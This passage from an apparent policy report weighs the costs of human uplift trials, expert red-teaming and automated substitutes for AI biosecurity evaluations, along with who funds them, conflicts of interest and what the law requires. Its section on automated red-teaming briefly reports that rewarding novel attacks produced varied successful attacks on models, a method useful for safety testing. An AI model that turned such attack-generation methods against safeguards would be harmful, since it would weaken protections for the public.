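The total is $95,200 to $306,000. Repeating the Mythos 5 round for all five models would have cost $207,200 to $666,000, so Anthropic saved at most $360,000 in participants' pay. That is a small sum for a company of its size, so it more likely left out human tests because they take time and suitable experts are scarce.

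Anthropic ran two new trials for Mythos 5 rather than repeating the tests on Mythos Preview. One used five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user. In the other, seven chemists worked with the model and three with the internet alone. Anthropic cut the programme back for Mythos 5.1. It repeated the team exercise on plant disease with five biologists instead of six, and reported no results from a trial with a control arm.

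Anthropic's STEM Fellows, who are members of its staff, also joined the red-teaming for the first time. Using employees avoids agency fees and much of the delay in recruiting outsiders, but readers have to trust people who work for the company that wants to release the model.

#### Carrying results over

When Anthropic skips human tests for a model, it relies on the results for a stronger one. For example, if testers found that Mythos Preview did not cross a danger threshold, and Opus 4.8 is less capable, then Opus 4.8 should not cross it either.

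The automated scores for Opus 4.8 support this fairly well. It scored 0.47 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 0.57 for Mythos Preview. On nine more general tests of life-science skills, it scored higher than Mythos Preview on one, the same on one and lower on seven.

The evidence on chemistry is weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 carries over findings from only two chemists, who had tested Mythos Preview. The only chemistry test used to compare the models was a general one in organic chemistry.

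Opus 5 was harder to judge because its automated scores were similar to those of Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in biology, citing weaknesses in Opus 5 such as checking its own work for longer than was useful. The company acknowledged that its automated tests may miss improvements in general ability that make a model more useful for research. Anthropic did not run human tests, which might have measured that usefulness.

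In July, Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the Virology Capabilities Test and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 scored higher, at 0.59 to Opus 5's 0.55. Anthropic doesn't consider differences this small meaningful. If Anthropic is right, the test can't show which of the two models is more dangerous, and a decision to skip human tests has to rest on other evidence.

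#### Safeguards in place of a trial

A developer can also avoid paying for a trial by assuming its model is dangerous. Anthropic finds it hard to say confidently whether its recent models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it assumes they could and applies the matching safeguards. A trial with novices would then change little, and Anthropic says it has focused on tests for novel weapons instead.

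This approach shifts spending to safeguards. Righetti estimates that recent filters for dangerous content took teams of engineers months to develop, and such filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. He still wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because early use lets developers reduce those mistakes. Without trials, though, a developer cannot directly learn whether a safeguard is stricter than necessary.

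### Cheaper substitutes

#### Automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming saves money mainly on retesting. It can repeat thousands of known attacks for the cost of computing, while a second round with the 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 would cost $13,300 to $42,750 by the earlier estimate.

There is weaker evidence that automated systems can find new kinds of attack. In 2024, OpenAI reported that they tended to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that didn't work. It also reported that training a model with a reward for attacks unlike its previous ones produced more varied attacks that still succeeded. These findings are OpenAI's account of its own method. They are nearly two years old, so current systems are probably better.

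OpenAI turns human red-teaming campaigns into automated tests, which can save money over several releases, but only in checking for weaknesses that people have already found. Neither the campaigns nor the automated tests measure uplift, because neither involves people trying to do a task with the model's help.

#### AI graders

Expert grading is expensive. If one expert spent three hours on each of the 28 plans in the Mythos Preview protocol trial, grading would cost $5,880 to $18,900. If an AI model graded all the plans and an expert checked ten, it would save $3,780 to $12,150, before subtracting the small cost of computing.

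The saving could be much greater for reviewing conversation records. Righetti asks how a team can go through hundreds of pages to find where models gave wrong advice. Participants in Active Site's trial sent an estimated 64,000 prompts. Checking one exchange a minute would take a person 1,067 hours and, at $70 an hour, cost about $75,000. A model could read 105 million tokens for about $2,600 at Mythos Preview's list price.

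There is less evidence that a model would grade accurately. A model that gives bad advice may not recognise the same mistakes when grading. Anthropic had a related problem with an ordinary grading script, which failed Mythos Preview on every item of one biology test. Anthropic believes this happened mainly because the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach the model had chosen. Taken at face value, the scores made the weaker Opus 4.8 look more dangerous than Mythos Preview. Anthropic now plans to drop the test.

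Checking an AI grader against experts is also hard when the experts disagree. Two of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4. Automated grading is most reliable when answers can be compared with a measured result. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, for example, scores models' predictions against unpublished laboratory results.

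#### Models working alone

In the Mythos Preview protocol trial, Anthropic also had the model do the task five times without a person. Those attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the 12 people using the same model. If each attempt used two million tokens, the limit in some of Anthropic's other tests, the five together would cost at most $1,250. The 12 people's time cost an estimated $13,440 to $43,200.

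These close results come from one task with small groups, and Zhang and colleagues often found that models did better alone than the novices using them. Developers therefore can't assume that automated attempts could replace the AI arm of a desk trial. Automated attempts may instead give an early warning of what skilled users could achieve, but they can't show whether a beginner would notice a mistake or could carry out the work in a laboratory.

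#### Shared task libraries

One of the practitioners who proposed shared libraries to Paskov and colleagues expected "huge economies of scale". The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, cost about $400,000 to write, which would come to about $16,700 per model if four developers each used it on six models.

Shared tasks already work to some extent. Anthropic used the same virology test and two longer virology tasks for all five models in the table above. But models improve faster than the tasks do. Opus 4.8 scored more than twice the experts' average of 0.22 on the virology test, so its score no longer provides reassurance.

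Righetti argues that this narrows the cost gap between benchmarks and trials. If a benchmark can provide reassurance for only six months, replacing it twice a year costs $0.8 million at the price of the Virology Capabilities Test. His estimate of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench is probably too high, but at that price two replacements would cost $5.8 million, more than the cost of two wet-lab trials. A library of tasks shared by many organisations is also harder to keep secret, and developers might accidentally train their models on it.

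#### Reused control data

A team that reuses an earlier trial's control arm needs only half as many participants. For a wet-lab trial like Active Site's, that would save $0.3 million if most costs are fixed and up to $0.95 million if all costs grow with the number of participants.

Anthropic has reused one human comparison successfully. Since April 2026 it has compared its models with the 57 skilled people who had already done Dyno Therapeutics' design task. Testing 57 new people for each of the last four models in the table would have cost an estimated $68,400 to $171,000. Reuse is easier here because the task is fixed and the score comes from a measurement. But when Anthropic adopted new measures that separated its recent models better, it had no human scores on those measures.

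Old control data become less reliable as people's circumstances change. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same group would perform differently six months later, because people get more used to AI. Suppose that 6.6% of an old control arm succeeded, 10% would succeed today without the new model because search tools have improved, and 13.2% succeed with it. Compared with the old control arm, the model appears to double the success rate, but the real increase is about a third.

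Whether an old control arm is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to know. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model with the tools of 2023, so an old control arm may be better there than a new one. A developer that wants to know how much risk one more release adds needs a control group with today's tools. Paskov and colleagues warn that if the comparison is updated every time, a series of small increases can hide a large change since the first trial.

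A possible compromise is to recruit a small new control group. A group of 25 people would cost about $100,000, compared with about $300,000 for 76. So few of the 25 would complete Active Site's main sequence that the team could not check the earlier control group's completion rate. But in cell culture, where 55% succeeded without AI, the team would probably notice a shift of 30 percentage points.

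## Who pays, and does the cost affect competition between developers?

Developers pay for the red-teaming and uplift trials in their own system cards. An industry fund, charities and governments pay for much of the rest, including Active Site's wet-lab trial. The tests cost too little to affect competition between the largest developers, but holding back a release can cost them far more than the test. A small developer would struggle to pay for a wet-lab trial, though the European Union, California and New York don't require one.

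### Industry and charitable funds

Active Site thanks three organisations for supporting its 2025 trial: the Frontier Model Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. It doesn't say how much of the $1.9 million each contributed.

Developers also contribute to the shared AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* puts the fund at more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided the money, with help from philanthropists, and the separate Meridian Institute awarded the grants. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

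Some AI Safety Fund grants pay for tests with people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) lists an uplift study by the consultancy Nemesys Insights and a Morgan State University comparison of how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

The fund is too small to pay for wet-lab trials regularly. Two trials a year would use up $10 million in about two and a half years, and the fund has already spread its money over many projects. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says that the money left after two rounds of grants will go to narrowly scoped research.

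### Public budgets

The UK's AISI is the best-funded government tester whose budget is public. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT describes this as enough to maintain current operations. With inflation at 2%, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices.

That budget covers all of AISI's research, so AISI's contracts are a better guide to what human testing costs. Most of the contracts in the table come from Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The others come from *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* on Stotles and *Human Uplift Studies* on Intelapp, two sites that republish procurement notices.

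| What AISI bought | Value excluding VAT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and a platform for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's wider effects on people | £5 million | Find a Tender |
| Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5 million | Stotles |
| Chemistry and biology tasks, expert baselines and grading, and support for uplift studies | £950,000 | Find a Tender |
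| Automated chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Find a Tender |
| A short laboratory trial in biology | £210,281 | Intelapp |

The first contract allows for uplift studies with an average of 200 people, each working about four hours. Twenty such studies would take 16,000 participant hours, about 70% of the hours in Active Site's single trial. A study with 100 people in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to about 69%.

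The other studies in that contract usually have about 1,000 participants, who each take part for 10 to 90 minutes. With them, the total is between 19,000 and 76,000 hours, so AISI would pay £66 to £259 an hour if it spent the full £5 million. That seems too much for recruiting and paying participants. The contract's value is more likely a maximum that leaves room for larger studies, since the notice allows for up to 25,000 people in one study.

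Find Tender's *Human Uplift Studies* describes the laboratory trial as a randomised comparison involving people with varying levels of biology expertise. The contract cost about $273,000 (assuming $1.30 to the pound), a seventh of what Active Site spent. The total cost was higher because AISI's staff also worked closely on the design, and the contract does not include their time.

#### The United States

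The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, has much less money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, gives the same figure. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the base budget at $11 million, while IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. These figures may cover different things.

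The government has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in fiscal 2027, partly to test for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, though he told a hearing in July that the real need was closer to $100 million. Five trials like Active Site's would use almost all of CAISI's $10 million, leaving very little for staff.

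#### The European Union

The European Commission buys its testing from consortia. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender divided into six lots. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and €2 million for offensive cyber risks.

According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the winners of the first of these lots have three years to model the risks, develop evaluations, red-team models and brief the Commission. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, the lot is worth about $2.1 million, only slightly more than Active Site spent on one trial. The six organisations sharing the work would each receive an average of €100,000 a year, which might pay for some expert red-teaming but not for a large uplift study.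 ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported in November 2026 that a consortium led by the consultancy Capgemini had won the cyber work.

### When a developer pays its own tester

A developer that hires outside testers decides what they see and whether they get another contract. By the earlier estimate, three people testing a model for 20 business days cost up to $120,000. A firm that did this for six releases a year could earn $720,000 from one customer, and could lose all of it after an unwelcome report. The firm may therefore concentrate on the risks that the customer suggests, or describe an ambiguous finding mildly, which would affect the results even if it falsified nothing.

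Publication rights give some protection. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lets evaluators publish without approval if they test the released model independently. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, also lets its evaluators publish without approval after release. But tests of a released product normally run with its safeguards on, so they provide weaker evidence of what the model could do without them.

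AISI argues that independent evaluators have more legitimacy partly because they can choose which risks to examine. A developer that wanted the same legitimacy could let someone else select the testers and agree in advance to publish whatever the testers find, except hazardous details.

Pooled funding makes a tester less dependent on any one company. A developer that dislikes a result can't cut off the tester's income on its own, and the tester has little reason to favour one contributor's model over another's. But all the contributors benefit if a trial finds that AI gives little help.

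Active Site's advisory board was a further safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum said beforehand that the board's review would determine whether and when the results came out. The Forum called the board independent, but its members included Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. There were good security reasons for a review, and the results were published. But developers would welcome the main finding, so its publication doesn't show how the board would have handled an alarming one.

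Public money removes the commercial interest but can bring political pressure. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

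Governments and developers also rely on some of the same testers. SecureBio (2026), which had tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, announced its work for the Commission as its second major government contract, after one from CAISI. FAR.AI, which leads the Commission's consortium, had tested GPT-5's safeguards. Their experience makes them obvious choices, but public funding doesn't remove their conflict of interest if they also hope for more work from the companies they assess.

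### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring expert red-teaming. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't require the testers to be biologists or chemists. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

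The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess each model unless they can show that it is as safe as one already assessed, or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code mentions human uplift studies as a possible method, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming, but doesn't require them.

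California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use third parties. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments and state how much outside evaluators took part, which can be not at all.

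SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so one that promised an uplift trial would have to run it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half the cost of Active Site's trial. A developer worried about the expense could avoid this duty by not promising a trial.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise relies on published frameworks and incident reports and doesn't require uplift trials. If Illinois's SB 315 or a similar measure requires an audit, the cost will depend on what the auditor has to check. At the staff rate used earlier, it would cost about $34,000 for two people to spend a month checking whether a company followed its framework, while repeating a wet-lab trial would cost about 55 times as much.

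Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A bill introduced in November, the American AI Security Act, would require a 30-day review by the National Security Agency before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The agency would do the testing, so the main burden on the developer would be the delay.

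Other federal proposals focus on disclosure and audits. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan is adding audits for AI systems that help build their successors to the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects pressure for frontier safety laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

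None of the measures in force sets a budget for testing, so the government contracts above are the nearest thing to an official price.

### Do the fees handicap domestic developers?

A common objection to mandatory testing is that domestic developers would have to pay for it while foreign rivals would not. The rivals could then charge less or spend the money on better models.

The costs are too small to affect competition among the largest developers. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1.9 million about every 15 minutes. The report relied on a single source, but an error of several billion dollars would barely change the comparison.

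| Developer | Yearly revenue or budget | One $1.9 million trial | Two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at the reported rate | $65 billion | 0.003% | 0.006% |
| A company at California's revenue threshold | $500 million | 0.38% | 0.76% |
| A small developer (invented budget) | $20 million | 9.5% | 19% |

Even six trials a year, each large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate, would cost at most $47.4 million. That is 0.07% of $65 billion, so a rival that spent nothing on testing could not noticeably undercut Anthropic with the savings.

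For the small developer, two trials could cost as much as employing several engineers. But few companies of that size train models large enough for these laws to cover. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $139 million, and a trial would add 1.4%. At the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, training costs about $14 million and a trial would add 14%. The EU's threshold can therefore cover companies for which a wet-lab trial would be a serious expense, and it will cover more of them as computing gets cheaper.

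The exemptions matter most to small developers. Those with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of SB 53's duties. In Europe, a small developer can use cheaper methods than an uplift trial, show that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or ask the Commission's AI Office for help. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a company with few customers can still release a capable model for anyone to download.

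Sharing trials would also help, especially if larger developers paid more. If four developers split the cost of two trials a year equally, each would pay $0.95 million, almost 5% of the small developer's $20 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a company with a thousandth of the group's combined revenue would pay $3,800. The larger companies would hardly notice the difference, although they might want more say in how the trials are designed.

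#### Are foreign rivals exempt?

The EU's Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, so a Chinese developer selling there has the same duties as a French one. The objection's assumption that foreign developers escape the rules does hold for a developer that sells only at home, and regulators may find it hard to enforce the rules against a foreign company that publishes a model's weights.

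The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison found no mention of external safety testing by DeepSeek or Alibaba, which fits the objection. But it found none by Meta either, while Z.ai reported external tests. A company's home country was evidently not the only factor in whether it paid for outside testing.

Governments can test foreign models themselves. CAISI's proposed budget for 2027 includes work on frontier Chinese models, according to Gates and Szakal. Such testing gives the US government information about the risks but doesn't make the foreign developer pay for the tests or delay a release.

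### Delay costs more than fees

The argument that testing affects competition is stronger for the time it takes than for the money spent on it. If a new model would add 1% to annualised revenue of $65 billion, each day of delay would cost about $1.8 million in lost revenue, nearly as much as Active Site's whole trial. Waiting eight weeks for a trial would cost about $100 million, enough to pay for more than 50 such trials. On the same assumption, the 30-day review in the American AI Security Act would cost $53 million, or $107 million with the extension.

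These are lost sales, not lost profit, and some customers would buy later. A developer can also do other pre-launch work during the review, so a 30-day review doesn't necessarily delay the launch by 30 days. But the loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

A developer loses less if its competitors have to wait too, because its customers have fewer alternatives. A rule that applies to everyone in a market may therefore harm each company less than delaying voluntarily on its own would. Foreign developers not covered by the rule would still gain, which is a reason to keep compulsory waiting periods short but little reason to cut spending on tests. Testing earlier versions of a model, or running trials on a separate schedule as Righetti proposes, removes most of the delay while leaving the fees almost unchanged.

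### Is the shortage one of staff or money?

Some independent support exists for the view Righetti gives in the METR post, that a lack of skilled staff limits the number of trials more than money does. The EU's code allows for cases where a developer can't find qualified evaluators. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who is sponsoring the American AI Security Act, says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Governments that hire testers often end up with organisations that already work for developers.

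But a lack of money can cause a shortage of people. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told the July hearing that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector, and that recruiting them would take resources. At the $206,000 a year estimated earlier for OpenAI's biosafety specialist, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 48 people, and Obernolte's $100 million would pay for about 485. For comparison, the Commission's AI Office has over 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

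A large developer could afford to pay more. By the high estimate, Active Site's core team of four cost $824,000 for a year. Doubling their pay would raise the cost of the trial from $1.9 million to $2.7 million. The extra $824,000 is less than half of what one day's delay would cost Anthropic on the assumptions above, so higher pay would be worth it if it sped up the trial and allowed a release even a day earlier.

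In the short term, higher pay mostly moves people who know how to run a trial from one organisation to another, because new staff take time to train. A developer that outbids Active Site or CAISI may therefore get results sooner while reducing the amount of independent testing. Righetti is probably right that staff are the limit for the next few trials. Money matters more over several years, because organisations with steady funding can train people and keep them. One-off grants are less suited to this, because if a team disbands when its grant ends, the next funder has to pay for much of the same learning again.
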